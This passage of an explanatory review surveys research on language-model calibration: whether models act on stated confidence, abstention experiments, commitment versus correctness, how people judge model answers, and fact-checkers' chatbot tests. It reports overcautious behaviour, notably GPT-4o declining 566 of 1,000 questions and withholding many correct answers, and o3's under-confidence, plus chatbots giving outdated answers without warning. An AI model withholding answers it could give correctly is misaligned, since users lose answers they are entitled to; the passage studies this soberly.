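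Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. The first part of this conclusion is doubtful on HLE, where the models' ECE was between 47 and 85 points, so a model that followed its stated confidence perfectly would still have lost points. The conclusion fits better on GPQA, where stated confidence was more accurate. There, the external threshold raised GPT-5 nano's score, averaged over all penalties, from 0.16 to 0.26.

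Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more positive conclusion using the four-option version of SimpleQA. They first measured each model's confidence, then asked the same questions with a fifth option to decline. The less confident a model had been, the more likely it was to decline. To test whether confidence caused the decision, they changed Gemma 3 27B's activations along a direction that separates high from low confidence. The share of questions it declined was 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

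The models also adjusted how often they answered when the researchers told them to answer only above a given level of confidence, but they didn't follow the threshold accurately. When GPT-4o's recalibrated token probability was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at an instructed threshold of about 46%, rather than 80%. Gemma hardly responded to the same instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most refusals at a threshold of 100%.

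The same study shows how many right answers a model can lose by being too cautious. Without the option to decline, GPT-4o got 637 of 1,000 questions right and 363 wrong. With it, GPT-4o got 300 right and 134 wrong, and declined 566. It made 229 fewer errors but gave 337 fewer right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

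GPT-4o also wasn't very selective about which answers it withheld. If its other choices stayed the same, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 69% of those it gave. The prompt encouraged it to withhold answers by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

### Commitment and correctness

A model's confidence can predict its decisions even when it doesn't reliably indicate whether its answers are correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, they saw each answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which meant showing it to a fictitious user, or to withhold it. Three of the four question sets were multiple choice. The fourth, HLE, required written answers, and only the four reasoning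 models attempted it.

Kumaran calculated two AUROC values for stated confidence. One measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separated answers the model committed to from those it withheld. The second averaged 16 points higher. In the reasoning models, it was higher in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. For token probabilities, the two values were about equal on average.

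Part of this difference could arise even if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model bases its decision on that estimate, the estimate will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 64%) but not correctness (49%).

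Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready a model is to commit to its answer. The model may instead misestimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate. The part of its confidence that doesn't predict correctness would then still predict its decisions. For users, the consequence is the same either way, because a model that is highly confident in a wrong answer will probably also commit to it.

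When a program asks a model for its confidence and then asks "Do you stand by this answer?", the second reply largely repeats the first. Treating the two replies as independent evidence would make the program over-confident. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran could predict whether the model would commit to its answer with an AUROC of 94%, using activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen the question about committing. The same activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 66%.

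These results are compatible with the finding that models ignore penalties, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a model always withholds answers below 60% confidence and gives the rest. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly. But if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should withhold everything below 91%, so its 60% threshold is far too low. A developer who knows this ratio should set the threshold in the program's code and not leave it to the model.

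### How people judge a model's answers

In ordinary conversation, a model rarely gives a percentage unless the user asks for one, so people judge its confidence from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence.

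The answers came from three older models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o) wrote short answers to trivia questions. The researchers measured confidence with token probabilities, using those of the option letters for multiple choice and P(True) for written answers.

| Questions and model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
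|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Written answers, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants who thought they knew a subject did no better. With GPT-3.5, their estimates had an expected calibration error of 29 points, the same as everyone else's.

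In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave lower estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For the trivia questions, the long explanations had a median of 95 words and the short ones 24.

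The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the responses where this was already true. People's estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This suggests that much of the problem lies in how models word their explanations, and that people can use wording that reflects the model's confidence.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The cost formula above assumes that a review corrects every error, but using these participants' answers instead of the model's would have made the results slightly less accurate. A useful reviewer needs expertise or a reliable source to check.

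### A confident tone is not a percentage

Anyone can test a stated confidence of 95% by grading enough answers given with that confidence, but an assured tone provides no figure to test. A model that writes "The award went to Michio Sugeno" without hedging might still state less than 100% confidence if asked. Evidence that chatbots sound too sure of themselves therefore doesn't show that their stated percentages are too high, or vice versa.

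For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They graded the answers to 22 of the questions on criteria that included whether the answers were accurate, up to date and consistent, and whether they communicated uncertainty.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

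The study shows that a chatbot can give a reader a wrong answer with no warning. It didn't compare stated probabilities with accuracy, so it can't show how well calibrated chatbots are, even though the report's subtitle describes them as having a "confidence problem". Asking again may reveal an inconsistent answer, but if the chatbot gives the same outdated figure every day, the reader has to check the date and the source.

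Full Fact has also described individual errors, such as Grok misidentifying a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Such cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because fact-checkers tend to write about mistakes.

The British consumer organisation Which? notes that most of the AI tools it tested carry disclaimers saying they will make mistakes. These disclaimers are honest, but a warning attached to every answer can't help a reader decide which answers to check.

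### Ranking, filtering and reading a single figure

Stated confidence is most useful for deciding which answers to check first, because this requires only that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong and someone has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would find about 6 errors. Now assume that confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Checking the 20 answers with the lowest scores would then find about 13 errors at an AUROC of 78%, the figure for P(True) in the trivia experiment, and about 8 at 59%, the figure for people.

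Even the better ranking leaves 17 errors among the unchecked answers. The trivia experiment may also overstate how well P(True) ranks answers, because the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of P(True) values. For stated confidence, Kumaran found that AUROC for correctness ranged from 51% to 77%, depending on the model, questions and prompt. An AUROC of 51% is barely better than chance, so ranking answers by stated confidence also needs a test on graded answers.

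A developer can reasonably use a stated-confidence threshold to filter answers once they have measured how accurate the accepted answers are on similar questions. The threshold does not have to match that accuracy. If answers with a stated confidence of 97% or more are right 90% of the time, and 90% is good enough, the developer can still use 97% as the cut-off.

On hard written questions, models have often stated about 90% confidence while getting most answers wrong, so the evidence does not support reading "95%" as a measured error rate of 5%. Models that state the same confidence can also differ widely in accuracy. On HLE, Gemini 3 Flash and Google's much smaller Gemma 3n both stated a little under 90% on average, but their estimated accuracies were 38% and 3%. Comparing their stated percentages would therefore give a user almost no help in choosing between their answers.

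A low stated confidence needs the same care as a high one. OpenAI's o3 was so under-confident on the multiple-choice science trivia in SciQ that a user who discarded every answer with a stated confidence below 85% would probably have lost many correct ones. If an answer is easy to check, low confidence is a reason to look it up. If checking is impossible, the user has to compare the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of having none, and graded answers from similar questions are a better guide to that choice than the model's stated confidence.
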